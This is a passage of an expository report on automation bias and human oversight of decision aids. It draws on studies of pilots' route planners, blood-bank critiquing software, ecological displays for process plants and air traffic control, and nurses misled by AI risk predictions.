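The sketching version protected pilots from one bad suggestion but also deprived them of good ones. In the second case, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across the route. Four of the ten sketching pilots went around its southern end, where the storm looked smaller than the one to the north, while every pilot who received an automatic suggestion went north. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel because of headwinds. Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind display.

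The San Antonio case was harder still for the sketching group. Two pilots made six attempts each before settling on a route, and one went all the way around the eastern side of the weather, using 24% more fuel than the better western route would have needed. Another produced the same poor route as the computer, without its help. He chose each leg to avoid the nearest storm, so he never compared east with west. In the debriefing he, too, said that west was clearly better.

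Keeping people involved therefore does not guarantee that they will look at the right information. Some pilots looked at the forecast when they needed the current weather, apparently without realising which one was on the screen. Layton and colleagues recommend making that distinction highly visible, not merely including it. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a similar problem with the small "DR" on their receiver.

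The researchers mainly propose that the computer offer the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south, so that the pilot would have to look at the data to choose between them. They also suggest that the computer warn the pilot when a route runs close to a developing storm, or withhold such a route. But they caution that people may fixate on the options offered and miss a better one, and they did not test any of these changes.

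### A program that comments on the person's own work

With a critiquing system, the user starts on a solution before the software responds. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines such a system as software that takes a description of the problem and the user's partial or finished solution, and returns a critique. It can be useful even with limited knowledge because it does not have to solve the whole problem. A program that contains only the rule that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease cannot choose a treatment, but it can warn a doctor who prescribes that drug to such a patient.

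Blood banks provided a good test. Before a transfusion, a laboratory has to find out whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. A technologist mixes the patient's serum with a set of test cells whose surface markers, called antigens, are known. If a cell carrying a certain antigen does not react, the technologist can usually rule out the matching antibody. Suppose there are three cells and only two candidates, anti-K and anti-E:

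| Test cell | Carries K | Carries E | Reacts with the patient's serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cell 2 carries E and does not react, so the technologist can rule out anti-E. None of the cells that failed to react carries K, so anti-K remains possible. If she crosses out anti-K by mistake, a critic can flag the mistake at once and show the rows that contradict it. A real set of cells involves many more antigens, and a patient may have several antibodies, so such mistakes are easy to make and hard to spot.

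In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who had a critic of this kind with a group without decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic made fewer misdiagnoses. A difference that large would arise by chance less than five times in a million, so the critic almost certainly helped.

The study compared the critic with no support, so it does not show that a critic is better than a program that answers first. A result pooled across four cases is also weak evidence about the situation of most interest, in which the program's own rules are inadequate. For instance, a weak antibody may fail to react with a cell that carries its antigen, and the usual rule would then wrongly exclude that antibody.

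If a technologist rules out a weak antibody too hastily, a critic programmed with only the usual rule will not flag the mistake. She is then no better off than if she had worked alone, and may be worse off if she takes the lack of a warning as approval. If she suspects a weak antibody and keeps it on her list, the critic may prompt her to cross it out, but by then she has a reason for her choice and can weigh it against the prompt. With a program that displays its diagnosis at the start, she might never have examined the weak reactions closely enough to form that reason. This is a plausible advantage for the critic, but it depends on her noticing something that the critic's rules do not cover.

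### When judgement before advice is worth the time

A simpler way to get the same order is to hide the machine's answer until the person has recorded her own. She then knows to recheck the cases where the two answers differ. Woods had a reservation about this in 1985, because the person and the program both do the same job when they might do better by contributing different things.

Suppose a technologist working alone is wrong in 20% of cases and a program in 10%, their errors are independent, and each case has only two possible answers. They will disagree in 26% of cases, made up of 18% where the program is right and 8% where she is. In another 2% they will agree on the wrong answer, and nothing on the screen will show the error.

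Now suppose she sees the program's answer first and adopts it in half of the cases where she would have disagreed. In every 100 cases, this prevents 9 of her errors and causes 4 new ones. The errors they agree on rise from 2 to 6, and their visible disagreements fall from 26 to 13.

Whether she should judge first depends on how well she settles the disagreements. If she settles 90% of them correctly, judging first leaves 4.6 errors in 100 cases and seeing the answer first leaves 7.3. If she settles only half correctly, the figures are 15 and 12.5, so judging first is worse. The two orders produce equally many errors at about 69%, the share she would get right by always siding with the program. Judging first reduces errors only if she can do better than that, which requires on-screen evidence that distinguishes the program's mistakes from her own.

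If judging first adds three minutes to each case, 100 cases take five more hours. In the favourable example this prevents 2.7 errors, or one per nearly two hours of extra work. That may be well worth the time when the error is a mismatched transfusion. It would make little sense for a dispatcher looking for a route that saves a few minutes, and a pilot close to bad weather may not have the time.

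In a thesis on AI-driven decision support, Zhang similarly concludes that recommendations can help but should come towards the end of the decision process. He argues that earlier support should be flexible enough to suit what people are trying to do at the moment. This is less demanding than requiring people to record a verdict first, and it may avoid the risk that they will defend an answer because they have committed to it. A tool could begin by plotting the relevant data or checking single steps, and withhold its overall answer until the person asks for it.

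Timing also affects how useful an on-screen comparison is. C14 calls for showing the system's interpretation beside the evidence, but a person who has already seen the interpretation may look only for evidence that bears on it. The pilots who were shown the eastern route had all the weather data they needed to question it. A tool for cases like theirs should probably show the evidence first, or at least present a serious alternative alongside its recommendation.

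### From rule-based advisers to learned ones

These experiments used programs with hand-coded rules, but their findings about users probably still apply to neural networks. A pilot who sees a finished route on a national map has the same reason not to zoom in, whichever kind of program produced it. The Ohio State experiment, in which wrong AI predictions misled nurses, also suggests that the findings still apply.

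Knowledge of the machine's limits carries over less well to learned systems. Layton and colleagues could say that their planner treated forecasts as fact, and a designer who knows this can show the forecasts' uncertainty on the map. The makers of a learned system often cannot list what it leaves out. A critiquing program with hand-written rules can also show a technologist which rule she broke, but a classifier that goes straight from test results to a diagnosis has no separate steps to compare with hers. Language models can comment on a person's reasoning, but the comments may be wrong.

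Airlines now use software that suggests routes to dispatchers. Aerospace America describes Flyways, a program that alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route, such as a small change that would catch better winds and save seven minutes. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions. The acceptance rate does not show whether they accepted the right ones. If half of the suggestions were good, dispatchers could have reached 32% by accepting 64% of the good ones and none of the bad, or by accepting 32% of each without being able to tell them apart.

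*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that many studies of medical AI judge clinical decision support by trust, reliance, acceptance, or performance on the task the AI was trained for, and so miss other ways it could help clinicians. It calls for realistic studies suited to the clinical field. Such a study of advisers outside their competence would have to include cases that the system gets wrong, like the San Antonio flight, and record what people examined before they decided.

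## Air traffic control and process plants: displays built on the constraints of the work

The designers of the flight-planning tool knew that it treated forecasts as fact, so they could work out what a better map should show. Designers of power stations and chemical plants can't do this for every fault, because they can't foresee them all. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, sort the events in a plant by how unfamiliar they are. Operators handle familiar events from experience, and for rare events that the designers foresaw, they have a procedure or an automatic controller. When neither the operators nor the designers foresaw an event, the operators have to improvise. Vicente and Rasmussen say that these unforeseen events are the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems.

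Vicente and Rasmussen base control-room displays on the constraints that a plant's variables obey when it is working properly. For example, water cannot appear from nowhere, and a pump cannot deliver more than its capacity. A fault changes the plant, so it breaks at least one constraint. If the display shows all the constraints that matter to the plant's goals, with every variable involved, operators can in principle see the break even if nobody predicted its cause. Designers often use a different method, in which they pick a set of faults and list the information an operator would need to diagnose each one, but this cannot cover faults missing from the set.

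### From purpose down to equipment

The designer finds the constraints by describing the same plant at several levels, in a scheme Rasmussen called an abstraction hierarchy. The idea grew out of research that began in the 1960s at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents had suggested that operators made their worst errors in unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated. Vicente and Rasmussen use five levels for process plants, shown here for a simple water tank.

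| Level | What it describes | In a water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Supplying water without overflowing or running dry |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy or information | Water in, minus water out, equals the change in the water stored |
| Generalised function | The basic jobs the plant does | Filling, storing and draining |
| Physical function | The components and their connections | The pump's capacity and the position of each valve |
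| Physical form | Where things are and what they look like | The tank stands behind the boiler house |

Moving up a level explains why something is there (the pump runs to fill the tank), and moving down explains how it works (the tank fills by means of the pump). These means-ends links make diagnosis quicker because an operator can find the failed function and ignore equipment that does not serve it. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to repairing a television, where a repairer who decides that the power supply has failed needs to check only the parts connected to it.

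Traditional control panels have one indicator for each sensor, so operators must work out the system's higher-level properties in their heads. In a companion paper, Vicente and Rasmussen argue for "smart" instruments that show those properties directly.

The form of the display also matters, because people would rather react to what they see than reason about it. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. The people who calculated were exactly right more often, but the spread of their answers was more than ten times as wide. Vicente and Rasmussen therefore want each constraint to have its own visual cue that always means the same thing.

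Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant used the water level in one vessel, the pressuriser, to judge how much water the cooling system held. This was a good guide in normal conditions. During the 1979 accident, the coolant reached its boiling point and pockets of steam formed, so the level stopped reflecting the amount of water, but the operators kept using it. A display that compared the coolant's temperature with its boiling point would have given them a cue that stayed valid.

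### A tank with a stuck gauge

Suppose a tank with a surface area of 2 square metres receives 10 litres of water a second and loses 7. It gains 3 litres a second, or 0.18 cubic metres a minute. Dividing by the area shows that the level must rise by 9 centimetres a minute.

An automatic controller is raising the level in a tank from 1.0 to 1.5 metres when the gauge sticks at 1.0. Because the reading stays half a metre below the target, the controller keeps filling the tank. An operator with three separate dials sees 10, 7 and 1.0, all normal values. If the tank is 2 metres tall, it overflows after about 11 minutes.

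An ecological display could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it. A line joining the ends of the bars would tilt more as the flows differed more, showing how fast the level should be changing. Beside the line, the display would plot both the measured level and the level expected from the flows. After two minutes, the expected level would be 1.18 metres and the measured level would still be 1.0. The designer does not need to have thought of stuck gauges, because the display would show any mismatch between the two levels, including one caused by a leak or a faulty flow meter.

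For the same reason, the gap does not show which instrument is wrong, or whether any is. At least four explanations fit the readings. The operator can tell some of these apart by closing the outlet valve for a minute and watching the gauge.

| Explanation | What is really happening | What the gauge does when the outlet is closed |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge is stuck | The level is rising by 9 cm a minute | Stays at 1.0 m |
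| The inflow meter reads 3 litres a second too high | 7 in, 7 out, level steady | Rises by 21 cm a minute |
| The outflow meter reads 3 litres a second too low | 10 in, 10 out, level steady | Rises by 30 cm a minute |
| The tank is leaking 3 litres a second | 10 in, 7 out through the pipe, 3 onto the floor | Rises by 21 cm a minute |

This test identifies a stuck gauge or a faulty outflow meter, but it can't distinguish a leak from a faulty inflow meter. Someone has to check the floor for leaked liquid to tell which it is.

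A computer could check the mass balance too. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that control engineers use the same relations for automatic fault detection, much as the fridge monitor compared each temperature reading with a prediction. For this tank, a mass balance alarm would be easy to add, and a busy operator would probably notice it sooner than a gap on a graph. The display is more useful after the alarm, when someone has to choose among the four explanations using evidence the computer doesn't have, such as a puddle.

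The method also requires the designer to know the constraint in advance, though not to predict the fault, and Vicente and Rasmussen accept this requirement as a limit. For example, the tank's equation assumes that water has a constant density. If the water starts to boil, steam bubbles raise the level without adding any water, and the display shows a broken balance even though every instrument is right and nothing is leaking.

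Vicente and Rasmussen describe an early test using DURESS, a simulated plant with two heated reservoirs. One display showed only the equipment settings and the variables to be controlled, while the other added the higher levels of the hierarchy. Novices and people with theoretical expertise watched normal runs, runs with a single fault, and runs that broke the laws of physics. They received no training in fault diagnosis and no feedback, because the experiment was meant to test reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Vicente and Rasmussen call the results preliminary support for the method.

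### When the display uses the faulty sensor

The main objection is that an ecological display may use the same bad sensors that misled the automation. In *Ecological Interface Design*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Bijsterbosch (2015) argues that if the display shows related constraints at several levels, a false reading should conflict with something else on the screen. But Bijsterbosch adds that a clear picture of the constraints may also lead operators to mistake the displayed state for the real one.

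Some of Vicente and Rasmussen's own evidence supports this worry. They cite experiments in which people estimated the chances of various failures from a diagram that omitted some causes. People tended to ignore the missing causes, even after being told to consider causes that were not shown, and so did technical experts. In a study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram at all. Vicente and Rasmussen use these results to argue for complete displays, but the results also suggest that an incomplete ecological display could be more misleading than a row of dials.

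Suppose the tank has no outflow meter. To show the outflow anyway, the software calculates it by subtracting the measured gain in stored water from the inflow. When the gauge sticks, the measured gain is zero and the calculated outflow becomes 10 litres a second. The display then shows 10 in, 10 out and a steady level. These figures balance even though the gauge is wrong, because the software calculated the outflow by assuming that they balance. Leaving the outflow blank would mislead the operator less.

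One equation relates the tank's inflow, outflow and rate of change in level. Any two of these determine the third, so checking the instruments requires measuring all three. A second level gauge allows another check. If its reading rises by 9 centimetres a minute, in agreement with the flow meters, while the first gauge's reading stays still, the first gauge is almost certainly stuck.

Bijsterbosch reviews an experiment in a simulated pasteurisation plant that compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of the pipes and instruments, each with full and with minimal instrumentation. Bijsterbosch reports that people diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and full instrumentation. With minimal instrumentation, however, performance fell much more with the ecological display than with the conventional one and ended up slightly worse, although that last difference was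 not statistically significant. The false balance in the tank is one possible reason. A plant that adds an ecological display may therefore gain nothing until it also buys more sensors.

Noise, or random error in the readings, is a milder problem because the display can average it out if the operator can wait. Suppose the noise in the tank's level readings has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, so that the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 1.4 centimetres. In ten seconds the level should rise by 1.5 centimetres, and a leak that cancelled this rise would be hard to distinguish from noise. In a minute the level should rise by 9 centimetres, so the leak would be obvious.

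In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in some of the sensors of DURESS III, a later version of the simulation. At every level of noise, people with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than people with another display. St-Cyr's earlier thesis, *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design* (2006), also studied the effects of noise, comparing an ecological display with one that had a single indicator for each sensor.

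The 2013 result suggests that ecological displays do not depend on perfect data, but the study measured how quickly people controlled the plant, not whether they noticed a false reading. Noise is easier to see than many other faults, because a noisy reading jumps around. A stuck gauge gives a steady reading, and two wrong values can agree, as they did on the *Royal Majesty*, where the map looked right because both position estimates used the same compass and speed log. The tank's mass balance can miss a similar error. If both flow meters read 3 litres a second too high, the difference between them is still correct and the balance holds, but the people downstream get 4 litres a second instead of 7.

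Several experiments have contradicted the fear that operators will go on trusting an ecological display when its data are unreliable, according to researchers at Delft, who cite *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, 2015) for an overview. They also cite it for the point that these displays are not automatically intuitive and that people need training and a deep understanding to use them well. They conclude that an ecological display is not inherently vulnerable to bad sensors, and that what matters is how completely it shows the constraints and the links between them. This is reasonable, but it makes success conditional on that completeness, which the plant with minimal instrumentation lacked.

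How closely a display combines related data may also matter. Catherine Burns found in 2000 that people detected sensor faults fastest with a display that kept related data fairly separate, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the display that combined the data most. That display showed how the data were related without adding any data.

### Advice based on a false position

Vicente and Rasmussen developed their method for process plants and left open whether it would work elsewhere. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) reviews its later use in displays for drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers, including one for cruise control. Bijsterbosch's experiment was based on the air traffic version, called the solution space diagram.

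Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When a controller selects an aircraft, the diagram draws a ring around it that contains every heading and speed it can fly. Shaded wedges cover the combinations that would bring it too close to another aircraft. If the tip of the aircraft's speed arrow lies in a wedge, there is a conflict, and the controller has to move the tip into a clear part of the ring.

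Suppose aircraft B is 20 miles north of aircraft A. Seen from A, the 5-mile circle around B extends arcsin(5/20), or 14.5 degrees, to either side of north. The aircraft will conflict if A's motion relative to B points anywhere in this 29-degree wedge and neither aircraft changes course. The display then shifts the wedge by B's velocity, so the controller can compare it directly with A's heading and speed. The sides of the wedge keep their directions, so it still points roughly towards B.

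The wedges require data that radar does not provide, so the display uses ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions and speeds. Field studies have found ADS-B positions up to 7.5 miles from the radar positions. If B is flying east and its broadcast position lags by 7.5 miles, the software places B too far west, and the wedge shifts about 21 degrees west. It then covers directions from about 34 to 7 degrees west of north. The true wedge extends from 14.5 degrees west to 14.5 degrees east of north, so about three quarters of the dangerous directions look safe. Automation that uses the same data could advise the controller to steer A in one of those directions.

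The controller can detect the error because the radar screen still shows B in the right place, and the wedge no longer points to it. This is easy to see with two aircraft, but with eleven the wedges overlap and it is hard to tell which belongs to which aircraft. The mismatch also shrinks with distance, and the Delft researchers judged it too small to see beyond about 50 miles.

They tested explicit links between the two pictures. Moving the mouse over an aircraft lit up its wedge, and clicking on a wedge lit up the matching aircraft. Eight of the sixteen participants had these links. All sixteen were students or staff at Delft who already knew the diagram, but none had worked as a controller.

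Each participant supervised automation in simple and complex traffic, once with a fault and once without. Each run lasted a little over three minutes at three times normal speed, with about eleven aircraft in the sector. The automation gave four pieces of advice per run and carried out each one after 30 seconds unless the participant accepted or rejected it first. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 miles behind its true position, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand but told participants that a computer was generating it.

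| Measure | Expected effect of the links | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing the fault | Better | Better in complex traffic, no clear difference in simple traffic |
| Rejecting wrong advice | More often | Slightly more often, but not significantly |
| Agreement with advice | Higher when it was right, lower when it was wrong | Lower in simple traffic, whether or not there was a fault |
| Time to respond | Shorter | Longer in simple traffic with a fault |
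| Diagrams opened | Fewer | More in simple traffic with a fault |
| Manual commands | Fewer | 167 with links and 182 without, not a significant difference |

The evidence for better diagnosis is encouraging but weak. A difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and the researchers made many comparisons. The result also depends on what counts as a diagnosis. Bijsterbosch counted participants who identified the right aircraft and found a clear benefit in both kinds of traffic. The Delft group's later analysis also required them to explain that the position lagged behind the radar, and the benefit was clear only in complex traffic. According to Bijsterbosch, both groups could tell that something was wrong, but the group with links was better at finding the aircraft responsible.

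Participants also learned from the briefing that errors could occur in the position reports behind the diagram, so they had little reason to suspect the radar. An operator might not have that help. In the tank example, working out which source to doubt was the hard part. The experiment also gave participants independent evidence, so it does not answer the objection about displays whose only source is the faulty sensor.

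People often accepted the wrong advice even after finding the fault. Only three of the sixteen participants rejected nearly all of it, two with links and one without. Some participants thought the aircraft's position was off to one side of its track instead of behind. This would make a wedge too wide or too narrow, so they considered the advice inefficient but safe. They accepted it, adjusted the course by hand, and soon had to adjust it again because they had misunderstood the fault.

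### Taking over when nothing is wrong

The Delft researchers expected participants to check each piece of advice and intervene when it was wrong. Only six did. The other ten tried to gain manual control of as many aircraft as they could, whether or not there was a fault. They began each run by looking through all the diagrams to find problems and their own solutions.

In the simulator, participants could steer an aircraft only after the automation had given advice about it and they had either accepted or rejected that advice. Many people pressed "accept" just to get control, then did something else. The "accept" button was also above the "reject" button, which may have made it more convenient. The number of acceptances is therefore a poor measure of how many people believed the advice.

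The researchers conclude that the links mainly encouraged people to take over from the automation. Their explanation is plausible, since the diagram shows every safe heading and speed while the automation recommends only one, so a person who understands the diagram better will see more alternatives. People with links gave 39 commands that changed only an aircraft's speed, compared with 24 in the other group, which suggests they did find different solutions.

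The evidence that the links caused the takeovers is weaker. Judging by the participants' numbers, six of the eight people with links adopted the takeover strategy, as did four of the eight without. If the links had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about 30% of the time. The group with links also gave slightly fewer manual commands in total. Participants did often take over unnecessarily while using this kind of display. Across both groups, they gave about 55% more commands than necessary in runs without a fault and about 20% more in runs with one. Both figures come to roughly one extra command per run, because runs with a fault needed more commands.

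An unnecessary takeover is not always a mistake, because the person's solution may be as safe as the automation's, but taking over requires attention. Participants usually finished steering the aircraft they were already controlling before they looked at new advice. Some wanted to solve a conflict by moving an aircraft that the simulator would not let them control, so they steered another one temporarily towards a conflict with distant traffic, which they then had to resolve.

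As in the earlier example of a person checking 10,000 decisions, overruling a machine that is right can cancel the benefit of catching its errors. In air traffic control, the harm depends on how often people's own solutions create new conflicts. A test of such a display therefore needs to measure both how often people catch the automation's errors and what happens after they take over from automation that was right.

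The Delft researchers suggest matching advice to each controller's preferred way of working, but they note that this would be hard to tune because people may not respond consistently to the same situation. Matching could also make wrong advice more persuasive. A simpler change would be to add a separate "take control" button, so that controllers could take control of an aircraft without first accepting advice. This would not stop unnecessary takeovers, but it would distinguish them from real agreement, so designers could see which good advice controllers tend to replace.

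## Hospital alarms and patient-risk predictions shown against the patient's data

Many participants in the Delft experiment took control of aircraft that the automation was already handling well. In a much larger experiment with hospital displays, nurses made the opposite mistake by following a computer's prediction when it was wrong, even though the patient's data were on the same screen. This result raises doubts about situated displays, which earlier hospital research by some of the same people had supported.

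### A pop-up alert against a permanent picture

Hospital software uses pop-up alerts to discourage doctors from ordering unnecessary scans, but doctors often ignore them because many are false, they interrupt, and it is unclear what triggered them. Rayo, Kowalczyk and colleagues compared such alerts with an annotated picture that stays on the screen, does not interrupt, and varies the strength of its guidance (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Alerts and Dynamically Annotated Visualizations (DAVs)*, 2015).

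Suppose a man comes in with a headache and his doctor orders a head scan. The software has no record of an injury, so it rates the scan as unnecessary, but the man fell down the stairs that morning. A pop-up that reads "scan not recommended" gives the doctor little to check. A permanent display could show the facts behind the rating, including "no injury recorded", and a doctor who has heard about the fall would see what is wrong. (This is an illustration, not one of the study's cases.)

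Nine attending physicians and 11 residents, who were still in training, ordered tests for 11 simulated patients. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one form of support. With alerts, 34% of imaging orders were inappropriate, compared with 18% with the annotated picture. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. The physicians also rated the picture as easier to understand, more clinically relevant, and clearer about how the algorithm worked.

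The two forms of support differed in several ways, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the visible data and how much from the lack of interruption. It also compared them only with each other, so it does not show how well the physicians would have done without guidance.

Rayo and colleagues add that physicians preferred the picture for every patient, especially when the guidance was ambiguous or used inaccurate information, which are the cases that matter most for misalignment. But physicians can prefer a display that does not improve their decisions, and the lower number of inappropriate orders across all 11 patients does not prove that anyone caught the faulty guidance.

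### Alarms and scores without reasons

Jalaeian and colleagues draw on two later papers for their advice about context. One is *Situated Visual Alarm Displays Support Machine Fitness Assessment for Nonexplainable Automation* (2022), by Rayo, Horwood and others. As the title indicates, it concerns automation that cannot explain its output. Jalaeian and colleagues cite it for the principle that people can learn more about a signal from its context than its designers put into it, including whether the signal is relevant at all, as with the marathon runner's alarm.

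The principle would be useful for modern risk scores, because a nurse can sometimes judge a score without knowing the formula, which may be a trade secret. Suppose a patient's score jumps from 20 to 60, and the display plots it above his vital signs and blood results. Everything is flat except potassium, which goes from 4.1 to 42 at the same moment. A level of 42 is impossible in a living patient, so somebody has probably left out a decimal point. The nurse can discount the score until someone corrects the entry.

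The other paper is *Situated Interpretation and Data* (Morey and Rayo, 2024), whose subtitle describes its subject as explainability to convey machine misalignment. In the potassium example, such a display might add the machine's interpretation, such as "score 60, mainly because of potassium", next to the blood results. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the paper when they recommend showing the automation's model of the world and building aids that help people break away from the "inevitable influence" of automation that is wrong.

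They give no figures from either paper, so readers cannot tell from their heuristics how large the benefits were or how often people caught an error. Morey, Rayo and Woods do give figures for an experiment they published in 2025, and the results are less encouraging.

### The 2025 nursing experiment

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* appeared in npj Digital Medicine on 18 June 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). The participants were 450 of the university's nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. They worked as if monitoring patients remotely. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low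 ratings to the others.

Every version of the screen showed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results in a form meant to help users anticipate changes. The researchers varied what the AI added to these data. Its prediction was the patient's percentage chance of needing emergency care, shown as a solid red bar. Its annotations highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition.

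| What the AI added to the patient's data | How participants did |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline for the other versions |
| A prediction | 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct, 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading |
| Annotations | A similar effect, but weaker |
| A prediction and annotations | No significant difference from a prediction alone |

The percentages come from the article by Morey, Rayo and Woods in AI Frontiers. Ohio State University rounds them to a gain of 50% to 60% and a loss of over 100%.

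Neither the participants nor the algorithm did better in every case. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that people handled easily without it, but when those cases came with misleading predictions, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. In the missed emergencies, the system rated the patient "unlikely to need emergency care" while the data on the screen showed evidence of an approaching emergency.

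### What "more than 100% worse" measures

The 120% loss in the AI Frontiers article is the change in nurses' concern relative to how well they told emergency and non-emergency patients apart without AI. It is not a drop in the share of cases nurses got right, which could not exceed 100%.

Suppose that nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for stable patients, a gap of 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern about an emergency from 7 to 4, the change is 100% of that gap, and they are no more worried about the emergency than they normally are about a stable patient. A 120% change would lower the rating by 3.6 points, to 3.4, so they would be less worried about the emergency than they normally are about a stable patient.

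The losses are nearly twice the gains, which might suggest that nurses believed the wrong predictions more readily than the right ones. A simpler explanation is possible. Suppose a nurse always settles halfway between her own rating and the prediction, converted to the same scale:

| Patient and prediction | Nurse alone | Prediction | Halfway | Change as a share of the 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
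| Emergency, right prediction | 7 | 10 | 8.5 | 50% better |
| Emergency, wrong prediction | 7 | 1 | 4 | 100% worse |
| Stable, right prediction | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 50% better |
| Stable, wrong prediction | 4 | 10 | 7 | 100% worse |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is close to the real one. The nurse gives right and wrong predictions the same weight, but a right prediction changes her judgement less because she already leans toward the correct answer. This equal weighting fits a follow-up analysis by Morey, Rayo and Woods, who found that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were right. They conclude that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, and reject the explanations that participants were not trying or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

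The average would be the same if every nurse moved halfway toward the prediction or if half of them adopted it outright and the rest ignored it. A designer needs to know which happened, because in the first case the display has to change how nurses combine evidence, and in the second it has to get some of them to look at the evidence at all.

An average can also hide the losses. The midpoints of the reported ranges are a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If a predictor were as right as possible nine times out of ten and as wrong as possible the tenth time, the average change at those midpoints would be 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or a gain of 43%. A hospital that saw only this average would probably buy the system, and one patient in ten would then be in the same position as the emergency case that nurses rated as stable.

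### Why the patient's data did not prevail

The 2015 and 2025 experiments do not strictly contradict each other, because they varied different things. In 2015 both groups received guidance, which worked better in a permanent picture than in a pop-up. In 2025 everyone saw the patient's data, and the researchers varied what the AI added. Nobody saw a prediction without the data, so the nurses might have done even worse with the red bar alone. The 2025 experiment does show that having the data on the screen was not enough to protect people from a wrong prediction, even in cases that they read correctly when there was no prediction.

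Rayo attributes this to the prominence of the bar. He told Ohio State University that any effect the annotations had was "roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator". The heuristics include a warning about this kind of masking. They also rank displays by assertiveness, from showing data neutrally to highlighting, recommending, interrupting the user and finally taking control. Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to use the least assertive display that will work, because an assertive message can do great harm if it is wrong.

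But besides its colour, the bar had the advantage of closely matching the participants' task. They had to turn a screen of vital signs and blood results into one number for their concern. The bar already gave one number for nearly the same question, whereas the annotations only pointed to evidence that participants still had to interpret. A percentage in small grey type might have influenced them almost as much. The experiment did not separate the effect of the bar's appearance from that of its content. A follow-up could do so by showing some participants the same prediction in a less conspicuous form.

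Even if prominence is the cause, toning the bar down would only partly fix the problem. In the halfway example, suppose a fainter bar makes the nurse move only a quarter of the way to the prediction. Her loss from a wrong prediction falls from 100% to 50%, but her gain from a right one also falls, from 50% to 25%. With a predictor that is right nine times out of ten, the average gain drops from 35% to 17.5%. A hospital might accept that in return for milder failures, but the nurse would be no better at telling a wrong prediction from a right one, which a situated display is supposed to help her do.

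Lack of time is another possible explanation. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that over-reliance on automation is more likely under time pressure or a high workload. It also notes that hospitals often introduce AI to save clinicians effort, and that clinicians may save that effort by checking its output less carefully. Time pressure and high workload are good reasons to expect worse results on a busy ward than in the experiment, where people judged one case after another without thirty alarms an hour. But lack of time is a poor explanation of the experiment's own results, because neither of the two articles about it mentions a time limit, and people judged the same cases well without AI.

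Inexperience seems a more plausible explanation, since about 97% of the participants were students. But the researchers accounted for differences in clinical experience, and they write in AI Frontiers that studies show neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Participants also got the easy cases right without help, so they knew enough to read the data. Still, the twelve licensed nurses rated only ten cases each, and 120 ratings spread over four versions of the screen are too few to show how experienced nurses respond to the worst predictions. Experience with a particular predictor is also different from clinical training, and a nurse who has seen that predictor fail for years might know when to ignore it.

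The content of the annotations is the remaining possible explanation, and probably the most useful one for designers. Annotations that mark what an algorithm rates as relevant come from the same model as its prediction. If the algorithm misses a slow rise in heart rate, it may also leave the rise unmarked, which makes that part of the chart look unimportant. This would explain why annotations alone helped and misled people in the same way as predictions, but to a lesser degree. Jalaeian and colleagues place highlighting near the bottom of their scale of assertiveness, but they also count any technology that makes an inference as at least moderately assertive. The nursing results support the higher, more cautious rating.

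This explanation is also incomplete, because performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the wrong prediction, according to Ohio State University. In those cases, nurses could have noticed the disagreement by comparing the annotations with the bar. Jalaeian and colleagues expect that understanding the machine's computations will reduce overconfidence and "break fixation" on its answer, but annotations of this kind did not have that effect.

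Measured against C14, the screen with both additions showed the state of the world and part of the machine's interpretation of it. The nurse had to work out for herself how the two differed, and nothing on the screen prompted her to do so.

### Showing that a prediction does not fit

A counterfactual explanation can prompt the comparison by showing how the output would change if the input were different. Suppose a patient's heart rate has climbed from 72 to 104 over several hours and the AI predicts a 12% chance of an emergency. An annotation might highlight her normal oxygen level, the reading that most influenced the prediction. A counterfactual line could read: "Heart rate up from 72 to 104 since 22:00. If it had stayed at 72, the prediction would still be 12%."

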